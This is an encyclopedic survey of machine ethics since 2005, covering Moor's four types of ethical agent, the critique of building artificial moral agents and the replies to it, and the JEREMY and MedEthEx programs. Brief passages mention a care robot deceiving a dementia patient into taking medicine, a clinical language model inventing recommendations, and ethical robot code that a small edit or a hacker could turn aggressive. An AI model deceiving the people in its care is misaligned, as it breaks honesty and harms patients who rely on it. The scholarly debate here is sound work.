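# Machine ethics: the movement to build artificial moral agents since 2005

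## The research school and its four kinds of ethical machine

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines' own behaviour ethically acceptable. It became a research school in the mid-2000s, when a group of philosophers and computer scientists set out to build artificial moral agents, which are machines that make moral judgements about a situation without direct human input at that moment. Many of the researchers also wanted these machines to be able to justify their decisions. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, did most to bring the group together.

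Computer ethics, an older subject, concerns how people use machines. In *Machine Ethics*, the collection they edited for Cambridge University Press in 2011, Anderson and Anderson use vacuum cleaners to explain how machine ethics differs. If a person steers an ordinary vacuum cleaner around a room and harm results, the person has used a tool badly. A Roomba steers itself, and nobody can supervise its every move without losing the benefit of having it, so whatever ethical care its behaviour needs must be built in before it is switched on.

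Roboethics concerns the people who design, build and use robots. It took shape at a two-day symposium in Sanremo, Italy, in January 2004, chaired by the roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio. In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) names the organisers as the Scuola di Robotica in Genoa, a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome, which invited jurists, sociologists and philosophers to join the engineers. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui identified three attitudes among the participants. Some thought their work was purely technical and saw no moral responsibility in it. Some cared about near-term conduct, such as whether robots keep to social conventions, and others about long-term matters such as the gap between rich and poor countries. None of these attitudes concerns how a robot might reason to a moral judgement.

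In *Roboetica*, a set of conference slides, Veruggio (2015) distinguishes between several similar terms. He uses "roboethics" for the applied ethics of human beings, "robot ethics" or "machine ethics" for the code of conduct that designers put into a robot's software, and "robot's ethics" for the morality of a hypothetical robot with a conscience and the freedom to choose. He treats a robot with a built-in code as a tool and leaves all the moral responsibility with its makers. The Andersons' project belongs under "machine ethics" in this scheme, though it doesn't fit perfectly, because they wanted the machine to do some of the moral reasoning itself.

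### Asimov's laws and Waldrop's article

People first hearing about machine ethics often say that Isaac Asimov has already solved it. His Three Laws of Robotics date from a 1942 short story, as the Andersons note in Scientific American. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two.

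The term "machine ethics" first appears in connection with these laws. The science writer M. Mitchell Waldrop used it in "A Question of Responsibility", published in the spring 1987 issue of AI Magazine. Waldrop argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, so somebody ought to think about which values. He wrote that the world perhaps needed a theory and practice of machine ethics in the spirit of Asimov. The AI researcher Jaime Carbonell had shown how a hierarchy of goals could steer a program's reasoning, and Waldrop thought such a hierarchy might hold ethical concepts, though the hard part would be defining them precisely. He also expected people to benefit from the attempt, because a computer has no knowledge of us, and having to explain right and wrong to it would force us to get clear about them ourselves. The school later adopted this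 last argument almost unchanged.

The research school did not adopt Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. At the 2005 symposium Susan Anderson argued that the Laws are no basis for machine ethics, and that Asimov had come to think so himself. In *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, she draws on his story "The Bicentennial Man", in which bullies order a robot, Andrew, to undress and then to dismantle himself. Andrew has to obey because the Laws rank obedience above self-preservation and resisting might hurt one of the bullies. He is saved only because a human friend arrives.

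Anderson draws two arguments from this. The first is that if a robot really were like Andrew, it would meet most of the conditions philosophers have proposed for moral standing, such as the capacity to suffer (Jeremy Bentham), self-consciousness (Immanuel Kant) or the ability to desire the thing one claims a right to (Michael Tooley), and laws that enslaved it would be immoral. The second applies even if the robot doesn't meet these conditions, and it rests on Kant's view of animals. Kant thought that animals have no moral standing but that people should still treat them kindly, because cruelty to animals hardens people towards one another. Anderson argues that laws allowing anyone to order a humanlike robot to dismantle itself would have the same effect.

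The argument from Kant is the weaker one. Anderson grants that it gains force only as the machine comes to resemble a human being, and her example of cruelty spreading comes from fiction, where the bullies go on to insult Andrew's rescuer. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, objects that a robot that applied the First Law thoroughly might have to roam the world preventing harm to strangers, or obstruct its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. This objection does not depend on the robot's status, and a designer would probably run into the problem well before the question of robot slavery came up.

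### The symposium, the special issue and the books

The Andersons and Chris Armen co-chaired "Machine Ethics", one of eight symposia that AAAI, then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held in Arlington, Virginia, from 4 to 6 November 2005. (Another of the eight was about AI in eldercare, a field that supplied the Andersons with many of their later examples.)

Many of the participants' contributions were proposals for implementing an existing ethical theory in a computer. Three theories matter for what follows. Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the greatest net good, counting everyone affected equally. Kantian ethics holds that an action is right only if the agent could will its principle as a law for everyone, and that no one may treat a person merely as a means. Virtue ethics holds that the question of what sort of character to have comes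 before the question of what to do.

The AAAI technical report from the meeting contains a preface and nineteen papers. One paper describes the "Utilibot", a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, and Christopher Grau's paper is also about utilitarian robots. Thomas Powers wrote about a Kantian machine ethics of duties. Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed building ethical robots with deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission. Marcello Guarini discussed particularism, the view that good moral judgement does not depend on general principles, which poses a difficulty for anyone hoping to program such principles into a machine. Other papers covered the legal status of nonbiological machines and statistics about common sense as a safety valve. One paper is, according to its title, a critical view of the whole idea, and none of the titles mentions virtue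 ethics.

Eight months later the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published a special issue on the subject, with eight articles. In *Guest Editors' Introduction*, Anderson and Anderson (2006) described the aim as a machine whose decisions are guided by an acceptable ethical principle or set of principles. They wrote that ethicists were making progress towards consensus on how to behave in dilemmas, which is a large assumption, and that machine ethics had the job of codifying the results. *Why Machine Ethics?* by Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) comes next, followed by Moor's classification of ethical machines. The bibliography site researchr then lists articles by Guarini on classifying and reclassifying moral cases, by Bruce McLaren on computational models of ethical reasoning, and by Bringsjord and colleagues.

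Two of the contributors, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, published *Moral Machines* in 2009, which Wallach has called an early attempt to map the new field. The Andersons' Cambridge volume followed in 2011. Its five parts cover the nature of machine ethics, its importance, its difficulties, its methods and visions of its future. Philosophers and computer scientists with serious doubts wrote the part on difficulties, among them Drew McDermott, Steve Torrance, Deborah Johnson and Luciano Floridi. The part on methods runs from Asimov's laws through logic and neural networks to psychological models.

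Even the people building these systems did not agree on the goal. Anderson and Anderson note that McLaren, Helen Seville and Deborah Field were not comfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions. McLaren's program showed its user the ethical dimensions of a case and left the decision to the user.

### Moor's four types

Moor distinguished four ways in which a machine, or any other agent, can count as ethical. Wallach says Moor's terms have become well entrenched in conversations about AI.

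An ethical-impact agent is one whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anybody intended them. Moor's example is the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which replaced enslaved boys. Even a digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. The impact can change while the machine stays the same. Moor imagines a program, the "Goodman agent", that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year. It works well until 2000, when it starts to cause trouble.

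An implicit ethical agent is a machine that its designers have constrained to avoid bad outcomes without giving it any ethical principles. A cash machine, for example, checks the account, hands over the right amount and limits daily withdrawals. Cockpit alarms that warn pilots of the ground or another aircraft are also implicit ethical agents. Moor calls this a built-in virtue, but machines can also have built-in vices, as when a virus sets up a home computer to send spam.

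An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and uses them to choose and justify its actions. Moor compares it to a chess program, which represents the current position, identifies the legal moves and assesses each by how far it helps towards checkmate. An explicit ethical agent would represent the situation, identify the available actions, assess them by some ethical theory and pick the best. Moor had no working example and took his illustrations from fiction, citing Asimov's robots, though he thought their laws were wrong, and Robby in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, who cannot kill a human even under orders. As a realistic prospect, he suggested a system for distributing aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina. It would have to decide whom to help first, and might do so more competently and fairly than human officials did after Katrina.

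A full ethical agent also makes moral judgements across a wide range of situations and can often justify them, but it has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts and purposes about things) as well. Normal adult humans are the example. Moor left open whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent.

The count of four is a little arbitrary. Anderson and Anderson's 2011 summary of the scheme starts one step lower, with "normative agents", ordinary programs judged only by how well they do their job, such as proving theorems or keeping an aeroplane on course. It treats full ethical agents as beyond the list.

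### Why the explicit agent became the goal

Moor chose to focus on explicit ethical agents partly because they looked feasible. Full ethical agents might never exist, and he thought that aiming for implicit ones was settling for too little. He gave three further reasons for working on explicit agents: ethics is important, machines are becoming more autonomous, and programming ethics into a machine will teach us something about ethics. The first reason supports implicit agents just as well. The third is Waldrop's, and would hold even if nobody ever deployed the result.

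The argument therefore rests mainly on autonomy, as Anderson and Anderson explain. Designers can build safeguards into a cash machine because they can list in advance nearly everything it might do, but they cannot do this for an eldercare robot. The Andersons describe a demonstration video of a very simple one that did little more than give reminders. It asked a woman to show it her empty pillbox and then lectured her about taking her medicine, while a relative watched over the internet with no sign that the woman knew. It promised to tell her when her favourite programme was on, although nothing suggested it could cope if keeping a promise conflicted with a more important duty. When she had guests and sent it away, it said that she no longer loved it. A designer could fix each of these faults separately, but others would appear in the next household, and the Andersons wanted a machine with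 principles it could apply to cases its designers had not foreseen.

Their second reason mattered to them at least as much. Susan Anderson argued that people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify its actions, in language they understand, by citing the principle it used to work them out. In her view, a machine that got the right answers but could cite no principle would lack something essential. She therefore classed the work of a designer who follows ethical principles and builds limits into a product as computer ethics, and reserved the term machine ethics for cases where the machine itself reasons about ethical matters. Moor defined the field more broadly and counted implicit agents as a legitimate part of it.

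The argument from unforeseen cases is weaker than its authors seem to have noticed. A principle gives a machine an answer in a new situation, but the answer may not be a good one. Moor's robot, which roams the world to prevent harm, applies a principle in situations the principle's author had not thought about. The argument from justification is stronger, because people who can read the principle can at least see where it went wrong.

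The line between implicit and explicit ethical agents is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) says that in some cases the difference may be "only a matter of degree", and that an explicit agent need only act *as if* it had general principles. Both remarks are missing from the magazine version he published two years later. The Andersons' 2011 volume mentions a related worry, that a neural network trained on examples to behave ethically falls in a grey area between the two.

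### Where a chatbot fits

A great many systems now fall in that grey area. A present-day chatbot is a neural network that has learned from text, examples and feedback. It is obviously an ethical-impact agent, but it is harder to say which of the higher types it belongs to.

Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, reassesses Moor's typology against the European Union's AI Act, a law that sets obligations for AI systems according to the risk they pose. He classes most current applications, from autonomous vehicles to content filters, as implicit agents, arguing that their moral behaviour is hard-coded as safety constraints and does not come from deliberation about values. This description fits a simple content filter but fits a chatbot poorly, because developers hard-code relatively little of what a chatbot will say about a moral question. If a user describes a dilemma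 that nobody has put to it before, it will name the considerations on each side, weigh them and defend a conclusion.

A chatbot is an explicit ethical agent by some of the school's own tests. It can judge a dilemma it has not met before, which Anderson took as an indication that the machine was doing the ethical reasoning. It also acts as if it had general principles, which was enough for Moor, who expressly allowed that a machine might acquire its ethical knowledge by training a neural net. It has difficulty with the requirement about justification, because the Andersons wanted the machine to cite the principle it had actually used. A chatbot will readily cite a principle, but the same network generates the citation, and a reader cannot tell from the text whether that principle had anything to do with the decision.

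Czyszczoń accepts that the typology works best for expert systems and rule-based robots and less well for generative systems, whose outputs can go beyond the limits their designers set. His main concern is responsibility. He describes a language model that advises clinicians in fluent prose but sometimes invents its recommendations. If a doctor defers to the model and a patient is harmed, it is unclear whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor is responsible, and classifying the model as an implicit or explicit agent does not settle the question.

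Czyszczoń proposes keeping Moor's types and adding three measures, each tied to duties under the Act: complexity to risk management, autonomy to human oversight, and predictability to interpretable and traceable decisions. The proposal is purely conceptual so far, and he leaves setting thresholds to empirical work with computer scientists and risk evaluators. It also addresses a different question from Moor's. A regulator might use the three measures to decide how closely someone should watch a chatbot, but the chatbot could score the same on all of them whether or not it was working out what is right.

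## Deciding whether a machine should make moral judgements

The Andersons gave three reasons for pursuing machine ethics. Autonomous machines can harm people, and the Andersons expected more harm as cars began to drive themselves and armies fielded armed robots. The public might also refuse to let researchers build such machines without safeguards against unethical behaviour. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed giving up dangerous technologies, and the Andersons thought machine ethics was a more realistic answer. They also hoped to improve ethical theory, because a programmer has to spell out details that a philosopher can leave vague.

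Other researchers added their own reasons for building artificial moral agents. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reviewed these reasons and rejected them all. They refer to six reasons but discuss seven: inevitability, preventing harm, complexity, public trust, preventing misuse, better moral reasoning than humans, and a better understanding of morality. They object to artificial moral agents whose reasoning goes beyond safety, but not to Moor's implicit agents.

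Eight machine ethicists and commentators answered them in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). Each replies separately, and they disagree with each other nearly as often as with the critics. A year later Formosa and Ryan, a philosopher and a computer scientist at Macquarie University, published a more unified defence, *Making Moral Machines*.

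### Moral situations and moral roles

Wallach had written that robots able to make moral decisions would become a technological necessity. Matthias Scheutz, who works on robots that interact with people, argued that almost any everyday situation can become a moral one if a robot's action or inaction could hurt somebody. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think this standard is far too broad. By this standard, industrial robots would need moral reasoning because they have injured and killed workers, and an internet-connected kettle would need it too if harm includes leaking personal data.

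Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and holding a moral role that people have delegated. A therapy dog in a care home is in a morally charged situation, but its trainers make sure it is safe, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their main example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and correlates the caller's breathing and speech patterns with the risk of a heart attack. It passes the result to the operator, who decides what to do and bears the responsibility. Corti therefore has no moral role, even though a life may depend on it. If the claim that moral machines are inevitable means only that machines will be present in morally charged situations, it is true but trivial, since even microwaves and coffee machines are already present in hospitals. If it means that people will delegate moral roles to machines, van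 Wynsberghe and Robbins see no reason to think this is inevitable.

Fabio Fossa, a philosopher and one of the eight, replies that Corti is the wrong test because the operators, not Corti, carry out the task. If an emergency service automated the whole job, including the parts where an operator now uses moral judgement, it would have delegated the moral role whether or not anybody meant to. His example is self-driving cars, which people can forbid, build without sensitivity to the moral side of driving, or build with it. He prefers the last option. Formosa and Ryan add that an emergency stop happens too fast for a human to stay in charge of it.

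People who fully automate such a task do hand over a moral role, but they still choose whether to automate it. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, point out that governments do not have to lay landmines just because landmines exist, and that a law could require a human in the loop. Some of the school's own members agree. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who has built simple ethical robots, told the critics that they were right and that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. The Andersons said they had meant only that autonomous machines with ethically significant behaviour were coming, which does not answer the objection to inevitability. They would not let a machine act alone where ethicists disagree about the right answer.

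Later events fit neither side very well. In 2019 Winfield wrote that the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes. By 2026 many people were asking general-purpose chatbots for advice, though companies do not sell them as moral agents.

A chatbot that gives advice resembles Corti in that a person still makes the decision. But an emergency operator has training and handles one kind of call, while somebody who asks a chatbot whether to report a friend to the police may simply do what it recommends. Users create the chatbot's moral role by asking it such questions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins overlooked this possibility because they were thinking of roles that designers and institutions assign. Erica Neely, another of the eight, came closer to anticipating it when she argued that machines built for general use would end up in all sorts of situations, including moral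 ones. Moral machines still aren't inevitable, since companies chose to release a general product, but keeping a machine out of moral roles seems to take deliberate effort.

### Safety, complexity and trust

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that engineers already know how to prevent harm. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. Before the machine ethicists, nobody had proposed making a product safe by giving it moral reasoning. If safety is the aim, van Wynsberghe and Robbins want researchers to say "safe", because calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them.

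Fossa gives a good example of a safe robot that arguably acts wrongly. He imagines a very ill woman of sound judgement who has decided to stop eating, and a care robot that keeps feeding her without ever injuring her. Formosa and Ryan generalise the point, arguing that safety features won't make a robot rescue somebody who has fallen into a river, and can't settle which patient gets scarce medicine or when to respect a refusal of treatment. A toaster needs no ethics because none of these questions arise in its use.

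Sison and Redín answer that someone could build a separate rescue robot and that the law could keep humans in charge of triage. That would work in a hospital with enough nurses, but the Andersons' case for care robots starts from a shortage of carers. The objection therefore holds for machines with one narrow job but not for a robot that looks after a person all day. Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, would combine the two approaches. He imagines a wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls, out of respect for the user's independence, but takes them back when a collision is close.

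The argument from complexity, made by the Andersons, concerns cases that designers have not foreseen. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would deal with such cases by restricting where the machine operates. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, could not predict its next move, but this was no moral problem because it only played Go. Robbins later called this approach "envelopment". A dishwasher works inside a box, so it can't hit anyone, as a humanoid robot washing dishes at a sink might. Self-driving cars would be confined to zones with special road signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave everybody outside the zones with human drivers, whom they expect to be more dangerous, and that a car could still break down inside a zone or an animal could get in.

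Envelopment is a good approach wherever it is easy to do, and it may be the critics' most useful idea. It doesn't help much with a general chatbot, because users can type anything.

The critics' strongest argument concerns trust. They argue that people rely on machines rather than trust them in the strict sense, since a faulty machine disappoints its owner but does not betray anyone. If the public is instead trusting the designers or the development process, a code of conduct or a certificate could earn that trust without the machine needing moral reasoning. The Andersons reply that a machine earns trust through transparency if it can produce the principle behind its action. But Formosa and Ryan concede that moral reasoning might reduce trust. An ordinary bomb explodes unless it malfunctions, whereas a weapon with ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child, which makes it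 harder to predict. A care robot might also deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. Winfield noted that nobody had run field trials on the question. He would prefer a robot that could explain to an elderly person, in plain language, why it had just done something. There was thus very little evidence for the second of the Andersons' original reasons.

### Misuse and better judgement

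Some machine ethicists hope that a moral machine would refuse to help with wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that it is often unclear what counts as wrongdoing. In one of their examples, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner by car, but a breath-test lock stops the engine. In another, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine.

The first example counts against their argument. As Formosa and Ryan observe, the lock in the story cannot make an exception for the woman because it has no ethics. Poulsen would still keep the lock simple, because an ethical one might choose badly. Neely says that whether the robot should bring the wine depends on what the robot is for. A care robot whose owner has agreed to some care should probably refuse, while a robot that only fetches things should bring it.

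Winfield raises a more serious difficulty. He and Dieter Vanderelst showed that changing less than one line of code could turn an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one. A hacker has a single place to attack if a robot's ethics are kept in a few lines of code. Neely seems right to call preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building moral machines.

The claim that machines could be better moral reasoners than people predates the machine ethics movement. The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few humans live as moral saints but that a robot could, and Ronald Arkin later made a similar argument about military robots. Critics answer that judging a machine "better" requires a standard, that philosophers do not agree on one, and that consistency has little value if the machine is consistently wrong. They add that good moral judgement may require emotions.

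Formosa and Ryan reply with the example of a car about to crash. A human driver acts on instinct, while the car has time to take moral considerations into account, which they argue is better than ignoring them. The example doesn't fully support their case, because the car could weigh those considerations by a bad standard. Alejandro Rosas, a philosopher in Bogotá, gives a better answer. He argues that although people disagree about hard cases, they already share enough standards, in declarations of human rights and in democratic law, to judge a machine by. Those standards make it possible to test whether machines judge better than people, but don't show that they do. Winfield, who had tested a simple ethical robot on a balanced dilemma, concluded that the idea of robots resolving dilemmas better than humans was a fallacy.

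Another concern, raised by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, is moral deskilling, in which people who hand moral decisions to machines gradually lose the ability to make them. Poulsen compares this to Socrates' complaint that writing would ruin memory, and Neely points out that owning a calculator doesn't stop her doing some arithmetic herself. Both argue by analogy and offer no evidence about moral skill. Formosa and Ryan say that deskilling becomes a concern only if moral machines are widespread and people hand them much of their moral work. This was a remote prospect in 2020, but many people now ask chatbots for advice, so deskilling is worth measuring.

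The last reason, a better understanding of morality, withstands criticism best. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason, which depends on circumstances, emotion and evolutionary history. But the Andersons wanted to improve ethical theory, not describe human psychology. Formosa and Ryan cite a principle of medical ethics that the Andersons extracted from experts' judgements by machine learning. The Andersons say nobody had stated it before. Sison and Redín reply that people might have found such things by other means, but the same is true of most research. This reason supports laboratory work, though it does not justify selling the result.

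### Whether a machine can be a moral agent

Some critics doubt that "agent" is the right word. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders gave the most permissive account of agency in 2004, with three criteria. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system meets the criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer chooses to describe. A learning program may look adaptable to someone who sees only its behaviour and fixed to someone who can read its learning rule. An agent that meets the criteria is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. In *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, Floridi maintains that such an agent needs no free will, mental states or responsibility.

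*Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* objects that this gives moral agency a thinner meaning than philosophers and lawyers usually do, with no argument for the change. The objection is fair, and it suggests that the dispute is partly about what "moral agency" means. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, would drop the word "agent" from the field's aims. They ask separately whether a machine behaves acceptably, whether it can reason about ethical problems, and whether it has responsibilities or rights.

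Deborah Johnson has doubts about responsibility, and she and Keith Miller argued that designers should build technology so that responsibility stays "tethered to humans". Steve Torrance's doubt is about consciousness, which he thinks only organic beings can have. But according to Formosa and Ryan, he accepts that people could build explicit ethical agents that aren't conscious.

The Andersons answer both objections by separating doing the right act from being responsible for it. A being must act intentionally and, in some sense, freely to be held responsible, but a machine does the right act if it behaves as morality demands in the situation and justifies this by an acceptable principle it is following. The people who designed and built the machine should be blamed for its mistakes.

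This puts the Andersons closer to Johnson than the dispute over "agents" suggests. The position works less well when a machine does something its makers could not have foreseen, since it may then seem unfair to blame them fully. For self-driving cars, Formosa and Ryan favour filling this gap in responsibility through regulation, such as a compulsory tax or insurance policy for users. That would compensate the victims, though some people would still want to see someone punished.

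In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) distinguishes moral agents that can act wrongly from those that can also be responsible for what they do. The distinction resembles the Andersons', but Semler reaches the opposite conclusion. Semler argues, against views like Torrance's, that neither kind of agent needs consciousness, but that existing AI systems are neither kind because they have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. Semler therefore considers it wrong to delegate a moral decision to them even when their answers are reliable, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour. The Andersons' distinction does not answer this objection, which does not depend on the machine making mistakes. But the objection is hard to accept for a triage system that saved more patients than human staff could.

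Other critics make narrower arguments. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argues that people will own robots and be responsible for what robots are able to do, so they should design robots to serve and avoid making them moral agents. Ryan Tonkens argues that a machine that reasoned as Kant requires would be the kind of being that Kantian ethics forbids anyone to make merely for use, so building it would violate the ethics its builders gave it. Formosa and Ryan reply to both that the machines people can build soon are nothing like persons. A car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group has no moral standing, and its owner wrongs nobody by using it.

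Amanda Sharkey's argument is harder to dismiss. *Artificial Moral Agents*, a review by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, reports her as arguing that "ethical" cannot meaningfully describe a machine's decisions, because the machine does not care about human lives and merely decides as if it did. The Andersons would say that a machine needs to recognise feelings but need not have them, which is a good answer unless the aim is a moral agent in Sharkey's sense rather than right conduct. Patrick Hew argued in 2014 that a machine deserves praise only if outside humans have not supplied all of its rules and all of its means of getting them, and that no foreseeable technology would meet this condition. Neural networks have since learned many rules that nobody wrote, but people still design the training, so Hew's condition probably remains unmet. Among the ten recent papers that Reiter, Norman and colleagues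 reviewed, they found only Formosa and Ryan openly in favour of artificial moral agents.

### The call for a moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on the commercialisation of robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills", which would protect the public while academics continued to study the subject. Winfield called the demand premature because commercial development had not begun. Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, also accepts research but worries about early commercial use. In one of Herzog's thought experiments, a replica of a person's moral stances makes that person's moral decisions more efficient, which puts people who cannot afford a replica at a disadvantage.

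Opponents of the moratorium object that it is paternalistic. Weak reasons for building a product are not a reason to ban its sale, and buyers who understand what the machine is have some claim to decide for themselves. If the danger is that buyers will mistake a safe robot for a caring one, rules on how companies may describe their robots would address it more directly. Deskilling is a better argument for a ban, because it could affect people who never bought one of the machines, but in 2018 it was still speculative.

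Another problem is that the proposed moratorium covers only robots marketed as able to reason about ethics, and companies do not market general chatbots that way. It would probably have stopped the sale of a few care robots and left the chatbots on the market.

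## Choosing an ethical theory and building it into a machine

Anyone who builds an artificial moral agent has to decide where its ethics will come from. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial Morality*, named three approaches that the field still uses. In the top-down approach, designers pick an ethical theory or a set of rules and program the machine to apply it. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns its ethics from examples or experience. A hybrid approach combines the two.

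Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Moral machines*, called the autonomous systems of the time "ethically blind" because they made decisions without explicit moral reasoning. They expected machines to improve by degrees, on a scale that starts at operational morality, where the designers have foreseen the situations the machine will meet and decided what it should do in them. At the next level, functional morality, the machine itself can identify some morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them. The top level is full moral agency. A machine moves up the scale as it gains autonomy and ethical sensitivity, but it can have one without the other. An autopilot has considerable autonomy and almost no ethical sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on ethics may have some sensitivity and no autonomy. The scale roughly matches Moor's implicit, explicit and full agents, but it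 is more useful to engineers because it allows for partial success.

### What speaks for each approach

The top-down approach covers unforeseen cases and uses a theory that people can read, the same advantages the Andersons saw in explicit principles. But philosophers do not agree on which theory to use, and the theories are abstract, so somebody has to turn terms such as "harm" into something a sensor can detect. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) add in *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, that designers still have to encode all the relevant information by hand, which works only in a tidy environment.

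Allen and colleagues compared the bottom-up approach to how a young child learns to behave without being able to state a theory. A machine built this way can respond to a case that no rule covers. But it picks up whatever is in its examples, including mistakes, and it is hard to find out why it reached a particular answer. Zhong and colleagues think relying purely on learning can be dangerous for this reason.

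Allen thought human morality is itself a hybrid. In the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he wrote that people ask a few questions before they act, then review what they did and hope to respond better next time. He thought machines that could do this were a long way off, and that the question in the meantime was whether a machine with only some of these capacities would be better than one with none.

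In a hybrid system, which combines ethical principles with learned responses, the designer's main decision is which should take precedence when the two disagree.

### JEREMY

The Andersons began with the theory that looked easiest to compute. JEREMY, a 2004 program named after Jeremy Bentham, implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and displeasure. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how it works. For each possible action, the user names everyone affected and estimates how pleasant the result would be for each person, from 2 for very pleasurable to −2 for very displeasurable. The user also estimates how likely that result is: 0.8 for very likely, 0.5 for somewhat likely and 0.2 for not very likely. JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total.

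Suppose one friend would very likely find an outing somewhat pleasurable, and another is somewhat likely to find it very displeasurable. The first contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the second 0.5 × −2 = −1. The outing scores −0.2, so staying at home, which scores 0, is the right action.

Anderson and colleagues argued that an ideal version of JEREMY might follow the theory better than people do, since it would calculate strictly, favour nobody and consider every possible action. (JEREMY itself considers only the actions the user types in.) They gave up the theory because they thought it was wrong. It can require killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, and most ethicists think this violates the victim's rights.

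The Andersons turned to W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. He listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. But Ross had no procedure for deciding between conflicting duties. He told people to use their intuition, which, as Anderson and colleagues point out, lets them rationalise whatever they feel like doing. The Andersons wrote in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, that the hope of solving this problem with a computer was a major reason Susan Anderson took up machine ethics.

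Utilitarians objected that the Andersons had assumed what they needed to prove, because utilitarianism needs an exception only if it is already wrong about the case. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* defends the rival view that a machine may have just one duty, to secure a good enough level of expected welfare. The objection is fair as philosophy, but the Andersons wanted a machine whose answers ethicists would accept, and for that purpose it matters a great deal that most ethicists reject the utilitarian answer.

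### MedEthEx

The Andersons and Armen tried their solution in medicine, where they thought ethicists agreed more than in other fields. MedEthEx gives advice on a single dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health-care worker has recommended, the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

Whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind depends on three duties: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a score on each duty, from 2 for fully satisfying it to −2 for seriously violating it. If the patient will suffer severe harm without the treatment, trying again scores 2 on nonmaleficence and accepting the refusal scores −2. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores 2 if the refusal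 is fully autonomous and 1 if it is not, perhaps because the patient is misinformed, in pain or irrationally afraid. Three levels of possible harm, three of possible benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases.

The team trained the program on four of them:

1. A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should accept.
2. A patient refuses a medicine that would only ease some symptoms of a passing virus, having heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The worker should accept, because so little is at stake.
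3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he does not have cancer. The worker should try again.
4. A depressed patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, which has damaged his career and social life. The worker should try again.

MedEthEx works with the differences between the two actions' scores. It learns by inductive logic programming, which looks for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The four cases are the positive examples, and the same cases with the two actions swapped are the negative ones. The program starts with a rule that makes every action preferable to every other, then raises the minimum difference it requires on each duty until it has excluded all the negative examples. If this also excludes a positive example,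 the program adds another clause to cover that example.

It ended up with four clauses. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet all three minimums in any one row:

| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| 4 | −4 | 3 | −2 |

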